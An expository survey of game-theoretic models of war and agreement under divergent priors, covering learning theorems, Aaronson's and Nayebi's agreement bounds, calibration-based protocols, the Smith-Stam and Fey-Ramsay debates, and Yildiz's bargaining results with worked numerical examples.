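In the example, both governments knew what a pass meant. Suppose instead that they watch a neutral institute stage war games between teams playing A and B, and disagree about how well the games predict a real war. Both start by giving A a 50 percent chance of winning the war. A is 90 percent sure that the games are a good guide, in which case the side that would win the war wins each game with 80 percent probability. A sees a 10 percent chance that the games reward a reckless advance that would fail in a real war, in which case the side that would win the war wins each game with only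 20 percent probability. B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the games are a good guide and a 90 percent chance that they reward the reckless advance.

A's team wins the opening game. A believes the chance of that result was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if A would win the war and 0.26 if it would lose, so its forecast of victory rises from 50 to 74 percent. B makes the same calculation with its own probabilities, and its forecast of a victory for A falls to 26 percent. If war costs each side $20, both governments would have accepted any split that gave A between $30 and $70 before the game. Now A wants at least $54 and B will concede no more than $46, so no split is acceptable to both, even though they share all their information and made the same forecast before the game.

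More games widen the disagreement. If A's team wins 80 percent of a very long series, either the games are a good guide and A would win the war, or they are a bad guide and B would. The results fit both explanations equally well. A's forecast of the chance that A would win the war settles at 90 percent, and B's settles at 10 percent. Both governments now expect A's team to win 80 percent of future games, so their predictions about the games have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, even though they still disagree about the war.

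Acemoglu and colleagues call this an identification problem because the signals do not establish the fact in dispute. Their main result is that the problem can persist even when both parties are almost certain how to interpret the signals. In their example, adapted to the war games, A gives itself a 2/3 chance of having the stronger army, and B gives A a 1/3 chance. Both are nearly sure that the stronger side wins most games, but A expects that side to win almost exactly 75 percent of them, and B expects almost exactly 80 percent. Each also allows a tiny chance that the games reveal nothing about strength, in which case A's team could win any share of them.

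| Share of games A's team wins | A's probability that A is stronger | B's probability that A is stronger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | almost 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 80% | 2/3 | almost 1 | 1/3 |
| 25% | almost 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 20% | 2/3 | almost 0 | 2/3 |
| any other | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the share is 75 percent, A becomes convinced that it has the stronger army. But B thinks good games would have given 80 or 20 percent, so it concludes that the games are worthless and returns to its prior. The gap between their beliefs is always at least about a third, and it would be just as large if the two governments expected 75 and 75.1 percent, as long as each was sure enough of its figure. Each government is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that the other won't.

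Acemoglu and colleagues argue that B can be reasonable even though A wins 75 percent of the time. Their example is a country suspected of a covert nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites have near-conclusive evidence of a programme, but if they find it everywhere they look, they should start to doubt their instruments. The usual model assumes that everyone is certain how signals work, which rules out such doubts. Under that assumption, an observer who expected 80 percent would have to attribute an endless run of 75 percent to luck.

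Whether disagreement lasts as the doubts shrink depends on the kind of doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues find that disagreement disappears if the probability of a surprising share falls off exponentially with its distance from the expected one, as in a normal distribution. If the probability falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance, some disagreement remains, but its size depends on how differently the two sides read the signals. Suppose two governments start at 50 percent each, with probabilities that fall off as the square of the distance. If one expects the stronger side to win 75 percent of good games and the other expects 80 percent, they end up less than one point apart under the paper's formula. If they expect 60 and 90 percent, the lasting gap is about 26 points, which is enough to rule out a deal when war costs each side $5.

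A lasting gap large enough to cause a war therefore requires either the all-or-nothing doubts of the example or a serious disagreement about how informative the signals are. Two armies with different doctrines could plausibly disagree in this second way. Acemoglu and colleagues, like Blackwell and Dubins, also assume that neither observer controls the process that produces the signals. This assumption fails in a crisis, when rivals stage parades and leak documents to mislead each other, which gives each side more reason to doubt what it sees.

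### Few wars, and no two alike

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that two people whose doubts about the signals are small can come close to agreement for a long stretch before their beliefs drift apart again. They suggest that a common prior may be a fair approximation in that middle period. Governments never reach the infinite long run, so they could be in this period of near agreement, but only if they have seen a good number of signals and have small doubts about them.

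Wars do not supply many clean repetitions of the same experiment, as the trials in the example do. Even with those trials, A's army would need about 21 on average to build the lead of seven that allows a deal at $5 each. Two particular countries may fight each other once in a generation, and by then their weapons, commanders and allies have changed, so the last war is a weak guide to the next. If each past war multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, the two governments would need 46 wars, all favoring the same side, to bring their forecasts within ten points.

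Staffs can add other countries' wars to the list, but then they have to decide which ones count. An officer who thinks that armour still decides campaigns will look at a different set of wars from one who thinks that cheap drones have changed everything. The theorems on learning take it for granted that both observers see one series of comparable events. For wars, which events are comparable is part of what the two sides disagree about. (Fighting produces further signals, one battle at a time, but by then the war has begun.)

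### Honest conversation with a common prior

If evidence is scarce, the two sides might still make progress by comparing their estimates. The announcement procedure of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis always brings people with a common prior to agreement, but their proof allows it to take a very long time when there are many states. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved nearly the opposite of his initial conjecture that this possible delay explains why honest and rational people disagree.

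Aaronson requires only approximate agreement. Two people *agree within ε with probability 1 − δ* if, under their common prior, the chance that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. They need at most 1/(δε²) announcements, however much secret intelligence each side has. For a 95 percent chance of finding a deal when war costs each side $20, ε is 0.4 and δ is 0.05, so the bound is 125 announcements. When war costs each side $5, ε is 0.1 and the bound is 2,000.

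The proof is short. Let a be the estimate that A announces and b be B's estimate after hearing it. B now has its own information plus whatever A's number conveyed. Across all the situations in which A would announce, say, 0.6, B's new estimates must average 0.6, because both sides are averaging over the same situations with the same prior. B's estimates are therefore scattered around A's, and scatter raises the average of the squares by a definite amount:

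E[b²] − E[a²] = E[(b − a)²].

Here E is the average over the common prior. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is at least δε². The same holds when B announces its estimate and A updates, so each announcement raises the average squared estimate by at least δε². Since every estimate lies between 0 and 1, this average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements.

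It is also enough for each side to announce whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or close to what an outsider with the same prior would expect from the conversation so far, although the bound Aaronson proves for this version is about 3,000 times as large. The calculations are a bigger obstacle. Aaronson gives a method by which people with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians, and the amount of computation it requires doesn't depend on how much they know. But that amount grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and Aaronson concedes that the method isn't practical.

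The equation in the proof fails if A and B have different priors, because B's estimates then need not average to A's. It also fails if either side lies, and the rivals in Fearon's account have good reason to lie. If a government shares a prior with its enemy, trusts it to update honestly, and announces a 70 percent chance of victory, it should expect the enemy's next estimate of that chance to be 70 percent on average, however low the previous one was. That would be an odd expectation, and Aaronson remarks that real-life adversaries generally do not enter arguments expecting to convince or be convinced.

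### Honest conversation without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and capable AI systems would need to reach agreement, without assuming that they share a prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives the final bounds on that time. The bounds cover any number of agents and questions, and two rivals who disagree about who would win are the case of two agents and one question.

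Nayebi measures how far apart the agents' priors are with the *prior distance* ν, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each possible state. In the marshes example, the two governments' priors differ by 1/12 on each of two states and agree on the rest, so their prior distance is 1/6.

The agents begin by exchanging estimates until there is some single prior from which both sides' current beliefs could have come. They then adopt it as their common prior and follow Aaronson's procedure. The upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

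D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. The search for a common prior accounts for the D, and this is what makes agreement expensive. If the course of a war depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether a bridge holds or an ally joins in, D is more than a million. Aaronson's bound for agents who already share a prior does not depend on D at all.

Nayebi's lower bounds give the least communication that the hardest cases require. For two agents and one question, any method whatever needs on the order of log(1/ε) bits, which is very little. A stronger bound applies to agents who first construct a common prior in the way just described and whose beliefs shift only moderately with each bit they receive. They need on the order of

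Dν + log(1/ε)

bits, so the cost grows with the number of states and with the distance between the priors. Both lower bounds double when the number of questions doubles and quadruple when the number of parties does. Nayebi draws the lesson that developers should not try to align AI systems with a very long list of human values at once. The same arithmetic would count against a peace conference with a dozen delegations and a long agenda.

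Reaching agreement takes enormously more computation when the agents have limited computing power. Nayebi works out a case with two agents who have a common prior and very loose standards of agreement, but who must be hard to tell apart from perfect Bayesians. The number of basic operations they need has more than ten trillion digits. That figure is for one particular procedure, and more efficient ones may exist. But Nayebi also proves that for procedures that work by sampling, the computation needed can be exponential in D. The hard case is a pair of priors that differ only over some extremely rare state, which the agents can find only by drawing a huge number of samples. This is a serious problem for someone trying to prevent rare accidents, but it probably matters less for rivals estimating who would win, since a difference confined to a very unlikely state hardly changes the forecast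 unless the evidence points to that state.

The upper bound has a more basic problem when rivals have already shared all their information. Nayebi's proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a message that tells it something new. The governments in the marshes example violate this assumption. After they finish talking, they still disagree about the crossing, and each knows exactly what the other will announce next. No single prior could account for both estimates, and no further message will change either of them, so the search for a common prior would never end. The bound seems to hold only when the two sides' combined information would eventually settle whatever their priors disagree about. That case is real and useful, but Smith and Stam are concerned with disagreements that the combined information would not settle.

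Nayebi assumes that messages are honest, and argues that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder. A crisis would also break the assumption that each side knows the other's information partition, because intelligence services work hard to conceal it.

### Track records in place of priors

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) avoid the question of where priors come from by considering only the forecasters' records. A forecaster has good *calibration* if the events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, however it arrived at that figure.

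In the leading example, a doctor and a machine-learning model assess one patient a day. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model gives a probability for some outcome, the doctor replies with another, and they alternate until two successive probabilities are within ε of each other. Both then receive the actual outcome, and the next day they repeat the process with a new patient.

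Both parties must satisfy a condition the paper calls *conversation calibration*. For example, on the days when the model says 70 percent and the doctor replies 40 percent in the next round, the outcome must occur 40 percent of the time. The doctor is conversation-calibrated if the doctor's figure matches the frequency of the outcome in this way for every pair of figures and every round in which the doctor speaks. The model must meet the same standard when it replies to the doctor.

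Suppose there were 100 such days, so the outcome occurred on 40 of them. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On those days the model's 70 percent averages 0.33 and the doctor's 40 percent averages 0.24. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 difference between the two forecasts. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous figure by more than ε improves the average score by more than ε². If the parties are still that far apart on at least a share δ of all days, each round improves the overall average by at least δε². The average score is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds.

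The bound is the same as Aaronson's, but it relies on real outcomes instead of a common prior. Given enough days, the parties agree within ε in at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a share δ of them. Their final forecasts on those days are also more accurate than either party's initial forecasts, which neither Aumann's theorem nor Aaronson's guarantees if the common prior is wrong. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into a forecaster that stays approximately calibrated in conversation with anyone.

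The protocol needs many questions with known answers because calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts. If both parties round their forecasts to one of ten values, there are 100 possible pairs in each round, and 50 examples of each pair would take 5,000 patients. Collina and colleagues have a version for a single question with no history, but it requires two Bayesians who share a correct prior, which is the assumption the protocol was meant to replace.

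A government that claimed a 90 percent chance of winning every dispute would soon have a bad record, and its rival could learn to discount the claim. But in a single crisis, one exaggeration may win a province before anyone can check it. A state could even build a good record on small questions and then rely on that record to be believed about a large one.

The paper also has a version in which the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities and need only about 1/(εδ) rounds. But both parties judge the actions by the same preferences, in this case the doctor's. Two governments that want the same territory don't have shared preferences of this kind.

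Two AI systems could practise on thousands of questions with known answers before they faced a dispute. Collina and colleagues note that their protocol resembles experiments in which language models revise their answers after reading each other's. A good record on the practice questions would help in a crisis only if it carried over to forecasts of war, which is hard to test. When two rivals reach a deal and avoid war, they never learn who would have won. Outcomes are known only for disputes that ended in fighting, and those may be the ones in which the forecasts were furthest apart.

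## Formal models of war between states with different priors

General staffs have few comparable wars against which to check their forecasts, so they rely largely on judgment. In 2000 the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner criticised the rationalist account of war on this point, arguing that experts with the same facts routinely expect different results. Fearon had already accepted that this happens with real governments, and excluded such cases only because he defined full rationality strictly.

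Kirshner's observation does not explain why the experts differ. Some might have private information, or might be making a mistake. But if professional forecasters routinely disagree when given the same information, a theory of war should cover governments that do the same. It should also explain how two sides that openly disagree would ever stop fighting.

### A war over ten forts

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) model a war as a series of battles over forts. In each round, the two nations can agree on how to divide whatever they are fighting about. If they don't, they fight a battle in which both suffer losses and the winner takes a fort from the loser. A side that takes every fort wins the war. The number of forts each nation holds follows a random walk, rising or falling by one after each battle. Chance decides each battle, as in models that treat war as a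 lottery, but the two sides also wear each other down, as in a war of attrition.

The two nations have the same information and both see every battle, but they have divergent priors about nation A's chance of winning a battle, and therefore about who would win the war. Both update by Bayes's rule after each battle, and the war ends early if their forecasts come close enough to each other for a deal.

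A convenient way to write down such beliefs is the *beta distribution*, which behaves like a tally of imaginary battles. Suppose A starts as if it had already seen its army win eight battles out of ten, and B starts as if it had seen A's army win two out of ten. A puts its chance of winning the next battle at 0.8, and B puts A's chance at 0.2. They then fight ten real battles, of which A wins five. Adding these to the two tallies gives 13 wins in 20 for A, or 0.65, and 7 in 20 for B, or 0.35. After n battles, whoever won them, the two estimates differ by

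6/(10 + n).

Shared evidence does overcome the priors here, if the war lasts long enough. But a deal depends on what the two sides expect from the whole war, not from the next battle. If A holds k of N forts and wins each battle with a known probability p other than 1/2, its chance of ending up with all of them is

(1 − r^k)/(1 − r^N), where r = (1 − p)/p.

With ten forts split evenly, a 55 percent chance in each battle gives A a 73 percent chance of winning the war. A long series of battles magnifies a small edge, and it magnifies a small disagreement in the same way. Since A and B don't know p, each has to average the formula over its own beta distribution. The table does this for ten forts. (The numbers are illustrative, not Smith and Stam's.)

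| Battles so far | Forts, A–B | A wins next battle: A's view, B's view | A wins war: A's view | A wins war: B's view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5–5 | 80%, 20% | 96.6% | 3.4% | 93 points |
| A wins 5 of 10 | 5–5 | 65%, 35% | 86.4% | 13.6% | 73 points |
| A wins 22 of 44 | 5–5 | 56%, 44% | 69.9% | 30.1% | 40 points |
| A wins the first 4 | 9–1 | 86%, 43% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 30 points |

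After ten evenly split battles, the two sides disagree half as much about the next battle, but their forecasts of the war are still 73 percentage points apart. If fighting on would cost each side $20 of a $100 prize, the gap has to fall to 40 points before they can settle, which takes 44 evenly split battles. A war between equals over ten forts lasts 25 battles on average, so one side would usually have conquered the other before they learned enough to settle.

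Four straight victories for A bring the two sides' forecasts closer together than 44 evenly split battles do. B still thinks A will probably lose the next battle, but A now holds nine forts and needs only one more. Whether they can make a deal depends on the cost of finishing the war. If each battle costs each side 80 cents, the 25 battles expected between equals at the start would cost each side $20, but the nine expected from a 9–1 position would cost each only about $7. The combined cost of $14 is too small to cover a 30-point gap between the forecasts, so A fights on for the last fort.

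Smith and Stam derive two results about what happens after a war. A later dispute is less likely to end in fighting if the previous war was long. If the two nations do fight again, the longer and costlier the last war was, the shorter the new one is likely to be. The tallies suggest that this is because fighting brings the two sides' beliefs closer together, and they remain closer in the next dispute. After ten battles they still differ by 30 points about the next one, but after fifty they differ by only ten.

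### What is a prior made of?

Fey and Ramsay accept that a model with divergent priors can be mathematically consistent, but they deny that it explains much. In their view, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is the informational version of saying that nations fight because they like to. A theorist who begins with a common prior has to explain how the two sides' beliefs came to differ and how fighting makes those beliefs converge.

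Smith and Stam's model doesn't explain the original disagreement. Once they have fixed the priors, however, the model determines what follows, so their results about long and short wars could turn out to be false. Theories of private information leave similar room to choose assumptions, since outsiders rarely see a government's secrets before a war. The charge is strongest for a single war, because someone can always find two priors that would have produced it, and nobody will have measured them beforehand.

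A 2010 model by Todd Sechser tries to explain why weak states resist strong ones by assuming that the two have different priors. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, points out that the states in this model disagree about how likely they are to face each other again. The weak state thinks another confrontation is more likely than the strong state does, so it fights now to earn a reputation for toughness. Debs sees no clear reason why the weak state should be the one to think so. If anything, in standard models of reputation the strong state has more reason for concern, because it has commitments in more places.

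Fey and Ramsay also ask what a prior represents. Smith and Stam trace disagreement to "underlying differences in how actors think the world works". Fey and Ramsay reply that people get such ideas from their education, culture and experience, which are all information. On this view, which they support with Aumann's reply to Gul, two rational governments shaped by different experiences should still have a common prior.

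One test is whether the difference would remain if one side told the other everything. A's staff college could send B its lecture notes, case studies and the diaries of its retired generals. If B's officers read it all and adopted A's forecast, then A's education had given its officers information that B's lacked. But if B's officers understood exactly why A's officers think as they do and still found it unconvincing, it would be misleading to call the remaining difference information, because B would have no fact left to learn.

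In Fey and Ramsay's formal model, a country cannot learn its rival's theory and still reject it. They represent each country's "world view or theory" as an information partition, which divides the possible states of the world into cells. A rational country's cell always contains the true state, so if B found out which cell A was in, B would have to accept that the truth lay there. Real rivals, however, can study each other's doctrines for years without believing them.

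### Six states and a foreign war

Fey and Ramsay's other objection is to a claim they attribute to Smith and Stam, that two countries with a common prior must have the same beliefs whenever they observe the same thing. They construct an example to refute it.

Two countries, A and B, watch a third country use a new weapon in a separate war. There are six equally likely states of the world, and A would beat B only in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Both countries know that what happened in that war is consistent with states 1, 2, 5 and 6. They also have different advisers and military histories, which Fey and Ramsay treat as private information. A can use its own private information to narrow the possibilities to states 2 and 6, while B can narrow them only to 2, 5 and 6. A therefore puts its chance of winning at 1/2, and B puts A's chance at 1/3.

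Both countries then learn that the state is not 6. A is now certain that it will win, while B's estimate of A's chance rises to 1/2, so the news widens the gap between their estimates from 17 percentage points to 50. In a variation, both initially put A's chance at 1/3, but A cannot rule out states 2, 5 or 6 and B cannot rule out 2, 3 or 5. When both learn that the state is not 3, A learns nothing and B moves to 1/2. Shared news can therefore cause two rational countries that had agreed to disagree.

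The last column of the table gives the forecast that both would make if they told each other everything.

| | States A thinks possible | States B thinks possible | A's forecast | B's forecast | Forecast after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After learning "not 6" | 2 | 2, 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Variation, at the start | 2, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
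| Variation, after "not 3" | 2, 5, 6 | 2, 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The countries disagree only because each has withheld some information. In the original example, they wouldn't have to share it, because B could work out what A knew from A's forecast alone.

The example corrects an overstatement, but it does not show that countries that have shared all their information must agree. Smith and Stam's model is about that case, since its battles are public and its two nations hide nothing. Fey and Ramsay do not claim that the example rules out such disagreement. They note that Aumann's theorem still applies, and that a common prior rules out costly wars between rational actors when it is common knowledge that one of them must lose and that both could do better by settling.

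Smith and Stam replied in 2006 that they had good reason to drop the assumption of common priors. They wanted to study how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements by fighting, and they argued that their approach was useful for this. Their reply adequately answers the six-state example, which concerns a different situation. It is a weaker answer to the question of where the priors come from, because an assumption can be useful even if no rational government would satisfy it.

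### A proof that mutual optimism cannot cause war

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay challenge the widely held view that private information leads to war by making both sides optimistic. They begin with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins one unit from the lower, and each player pays a small fee regardless of the result. If either declines, neither pays anything.

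Alice should not play with a 4, even though three of Bob's possible rolls are lower and only two are higher. Bob faces the same odds and will refuse to play with less than a 4, so if he agrees, Alice can at best tie. The same is true for Bob, and once both know that neither will play with a 4, a player with a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so neither ever agrees to play.

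Fey and Ramsay prove the same for a large class of crises. The two countries have a common prior, and each draws every correct inference from what it knows. War happens only if both stand firm, because either can choose a negotiated settlement instead. The terms of the settlement may depend on the true state of the world but not on the countries' behavior in the crisis. Fighting is costly, and both countries know when they are at war. Under these conditions, no equilibrium leads to war. If a pair of strategies would lead to war, at least one country would want to change its strategy.

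The proof resembles Aumann's. Take all the states in which the countries fight, and let w_A and w_B be each side's average chance of winning across those states, s_A and s_B their average shares in a settlement, and c_A and c_B their average costs. A fights only when it expects to do at least as well as by settling, so w_A ≥ s_A + c_A. For the same reason, w_B ≥ s_B + c_B. One side wins the war and the two shares of the settlement make up the whole prize, so adding the inequalities gives

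1 ≥ 1 + c_A + c_B,

which is impossible if war costs anything. Fey and Ramsay put the intuition in terms of a hot line. If both governments know that they are about to fight and either can telephone the other, one of them will want to call with a proposal that the other accepts.

The argument works only if both averages use the same prior. Suppose A and B have told each other everything, each gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning, war costs each side $5, and the settlement on offer is an even split of the $100 at stake. The chances they give themselves add up to 1.4 instead of 1. Both expect $65 from fighting and $50 from settling, so they fight, even though every other condition of the theorem holds. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that divergent priors may lead to war in their setting.

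#### Mistakes that cause war and mistakes that do not

The theorem still holds under some kinds of bad reasoning, such as when leaders disregard unwelcome reports or fail to learn from the absence of an expected event. Fey and Ramsay show that war still cannot occur as long as neither country rules out the true state of the world and each country's information sets are *nested*, which means that for any two of them, either they have no states in common or one contains the other.

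If the sets overlap in any other way, war becomes possible. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples there are four possible states of the world, with probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8, and A wins in states 2 and 4. When the state is 2, A knows it. When the state is 1, A thinks it is 1 or 2, and when it is 3, A thinks it is 2 or 3. A more careful government would infer from its uncertainty that the state is not 2. A does not, so in states 1 and 3 it gives itself a 3/5 chance of winning when it is sure to lose. B knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and correctly gives itself a 4/7 chance. If war costs each side $5 and the alternative is an even split, both prefer to fight. The proof fails because state 2 is in three of A's information sets, so A counts it three times.

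#### Errors and priors as two descriptions of one game

Fey and Ramsay also prove that mistakes in processing information are equivalent to divergent priors. For any finite game between players who have a common prior but process information badly, there is a matching game between players who process it perfectly but have different priors, and vice versa. Every action has the same expected payoff in corresponding states of the two games, so the players have the same incentives. Fey and Ramsay conclude that the choice between the two descriptions is largely a matter of taste. They prefer to speak of errors because that at least identifies where the disagreement came from.

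The way Fey and Ramsay construct the matching game suggests that divergent priors are not errors in disguise. To turn two careful reasoners with different priors into two careless ones with a common prior, they make two copies of every state and label one copy for each country. A always believes that it is in one of the copies with A's label, and B that it is in one with B's. Whichever copy is real, one of the countries has ruled it out. But the labels do not affect who wins the war. The "error" is a device for reproducing each side's odds, and nobody who audited the two general staffs would find it in their reasoning.

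The equivalence limits what a historian can learn from behaviour. Two governments that fight because one of them fails to draw conclusions from the absence of an expected event may act exactly like two that reason perfectly from different priors. To tell these cases apart, a historian would need a record of how each government reached its estimate.

### Whether one side can refuse a war

Slantchev and Tarar argue that peace prevails in Fey and Ramsay's model because neither side can start a war alone, not because of what the sides believe. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning $100 and war costs each of them $25, so that fighting is worth $25 to each. Both sides know this. Suppose also that the settlement gives A $80 and B $20. B would rather fight, but the model allows war only if both sides choose it. A prefers $80 to $25 and chooses to negotiate, so B is left with $20.

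Fey and Ramsay chose these rules deliberately. They argue that if either country can start a war alone, optimism on one side is enough to cause it, so the cause isn't mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar reply that war already takes two decisions in the standard model, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. The proposer has to risk a low offer instead of making a generous one that would guarantee peace, and the other side has to reject the low offer.

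They also take the hot line literally. In their version, A is content with the status quo, and whenever B rejects an offer, A can prevent war by making another. Because B cannot fight without A's consent, A never concedes anything, and negotiations can go on for ever without changing the status quo. Slantchev and Tarar call this result "substantively silly", and it is hard to imagine Japan accepting such an arrangement in 1904.

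The theorem is closely related to the result in economics that a common prior would prevent purely speculative trade. Unlike a trader, who can keep things as they are by declining an offer, a government that declines to fight may be invaded anyway. Slantchev and Tarar therefore think that a model of a crisis should allow only settlements that both sides consider at least as good as war. This seems right for most disputes between states, since one state can usually attack another without its consent.

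Fey and Ramsay also argue that optimism does not last until the fighting starts. A government whose low offer is rejected learns that its rival is strong, and would now prefer to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar show that this argument depends on there being only two kinds of rival. Suppose B is making the offers, war costs each side $10 of $100, and A's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 percent. B thinks the three kinds of A are about equally likely, and gives the strongest a 30 percent probability. B's best offer is $15, which only the weakest A accepts. A rejection tells B that A is one of the other two kinds, but B still thinks the middle kind is slightly more likely than the strongest. If B could make one last offer, it would choose $40, although the strongest A would accept no less than $65. B remains optimistic after the first rejection and would risk war again.

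### Bargaining when both sides have secrets

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, dropped the theorem's fixed settlement and let one side make the other an offer. They first criticise Slantchev and Tarar's claim that, in the standard model, war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar call the proposer optimistic when it is confident enough to risk a low offer, so by definition only optimistic proposers risk war. Once a proposer is willing to take that risk, more confidence also makes war less likely. If B, the proposer, makes a low offer despite thinking there is a 60 percent chance that A is strong, the risk of war is 60 percent, but the risk falls to 10 percent if B thinks the chance is 10 percent.

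Fey and Ramsay then give both countries private information and try several definitions of mutual optimism. It might mean that both sides are strong, that their estimated chances of victory add up to more than one, or that no deal looks better to both of them than war. Mutual optimism is not both necessary and sufficient for war under any of these definitions.

In Fey and Ramsay's main example, each country's strength is a number between 0 and 1. Each country knows its own number, but its rival considers all values equally likely. A's chance of winning is 1/2 plus a quarter of the difference between its strength and B's, and war costs each side $10 of a $100 prize. If both countries have a strength of 0.5, each thinks the war would be an even fight, and both would accept any split that gives each side at least $40 rather than fight. But in the equilibrium that Fey and Ramsay calculate, A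 demands about $67, B refuses to concede more than $60, and they go to war.

A can't solve the problem by asking for $55. Weaker countries make smaller demands, so B would take the request as a sign that A was weak and turn it down too. A therefore demands too much to avoid seeming weaker than it is. By Fey and Ramsay's formula, about three quarters of all possible pairs of countries end up fighting, though the two sides' private estimates rule out every deal in only 2 percent of pairs. A few pairs, such as a very strong A and a very weak B, make peace even though their estimates add up to slightly more than one.

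Fey and Ramsay show that war is possible even when almost everyone is pessimistic. A and B may fight even if A and nearly every type of B would rather give up the whole prize than go to war, as long as a rare type of B is willing to fight. This suggests that mutual optimism is a poor summary of how secrets cause wars. The problem is that states have difficulty proving their strength, much as Fearon had argued.

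Scholars still debate whether rational rivals can both expect to win. Debs describes an equilibrium in which a strong and a weak country each see a way to win, because neither knows the other's capabilities or resolve. The strong country makes a harsh demand, hoping that its enemy will collapse in the first battle. The weak country refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then find that its enemy is unwilling to fight a long war. Debs applies this to the United States and Japan in 1941. Like Fey and Ramsay's examples, the model has a common prior, and the two countries' hopes depend on what each does not know about the other.

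### The same dispute with nothing hidden

If the countries in Fey and Ramsay's example could see each other's strength, they would know the exact odds, and B would have no reason to treat a modest demand as an admission of weakness. Fey and Ramsay, Slantchev and Tarar, and Smith and Stam agree about such a case as long as the two sides have a common prior.

When rivals have divergent priors, whether they fight depends partly on whether one side can start a war alone. Suppose again that each side gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning after they have shared all their information, and that war would cost each of them $5. Each expects $65 of the $100 from fighting, so A wants at least $65 and B will concede no more than $35. If either side can attack alone, as Slantchev and Tarar think a model of a crisis should allow, no settlement can prevent the war. If war requires both sides' consent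 and the terms of peace are fixed in advance, they fight only when those terms give A between $35 and $65. Terms that gave A $70 would keep the peace, because A would accept them and B would prefer war but could not start one alone.

Which of these rules applies depends on the particular dispute, and usually on whether either side is able to attack. Whether a theorist should allow divergent priors at all can't be settled this way. Fey and Ramsay's theorem assumes a common prior, and Smith and Stam's model assumes there is none, so neither is evidence about which assumption is correct. Even if priors do diverge, war is not the only possible outcome, since two governments that are each sure of being right could also bet on who is right.

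## Bargaining theory: when different priors bring delay, quick agreement or a bet

Two governments with divergent priors may be optimistic about their negotiations as well as about the war. Each may expect the next mediator to take its side, or a powerful ally to pressure its rival before the next summit. If both expect better terms later, it seems neither should settle now. Economists have long explained strikes and lawsuits this way, but whether the argument holds depends on how long the optimism lasts.

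### Optimists who settle at once

*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Muhamet Yildiz, 2003) studies two players who have to divide a prize that shrinks with every round of delay. In each round, one of them is picked at random to propose a division, and the other accepts or refuses. The players have the same information but disagree about who will get to propose. Bargaining power comes only from proposing, because the proposer can offer just enough that the other player gains nothing by refusing.

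Suppose two players are dividing $100, each round of delay destroys 30 percent of what is left, and each player is certain of being the one who makes every remaining offer. If there are only two rounds, they can't agree in the first. Whoever proposes in the second round will take everything that is left, because a refusal would leave both with nothing. Each player therefore expects to get $70 by waiting, and $100 is not enough to give both of them $70.

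With four rounds, they agree immediately. The table works backwards from the last round, and each figure is a percentage of the prize remaining in that round.

| Round | What each expects from refusing | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | proposer takes everything |
| 3 | 70% | 140% | no deal |
| 2 | 49% | 98% | deal, proposer keeps 51% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 71.4% | deal, proposer keeps 64.3% |

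In round 2, both players know that round 3 will end in deadlock, so refusing an offer means two rounds of losses. They can therefore reach a deal, but the gain from agreeing is so small that the proposer keeps barely more than half. In round 1, each player is certain of proposing in round 2, but that is worth only 51 percent, or about 36 percent after another round's loss. So they settle immediately, although both are as optimistic as ever about making the offers.

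Yildiz proves that two players will agree in the first round if they will stay optimistic for long enough. If each round destroys only 1 percent of the prize, they may refuse every deal in the 68 rounds before the last one. But if their optimism will last a little over 70 rounds, they settle at once, because an optimist who expects a rival to stay optimistic can't expect to get much out of that rival later. When a deadline is near, however, optimists tend to hold out until the last period before it, according to *Bargaining with Optimism*, a review of this research (Yildiz 2011).

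The theorem applies to two players, and Ali (2006) restates it in that form. Yildiz credits an earlier version of Ali's paper with showing that delay can return with more than two. The theorem also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and do not revise them much while bargaining. If beliefs were secret, each player would have a reason to build a reputation for optimism.

A more serious limit for the study of war is that the optimism must be about a player's share in a future agreement. Yildiz points out that the result can fail if the players are optimistic about an outside option, which is something a player can take without the other's consent. If each player is sure of soon having an option worth well over half the prize, they never agree, however long the game lasts. War is such an option whenever one side can attack alone. B's confidence lowers what A can expect to get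 from B by negotiating, but not what A expects to win by fighting.

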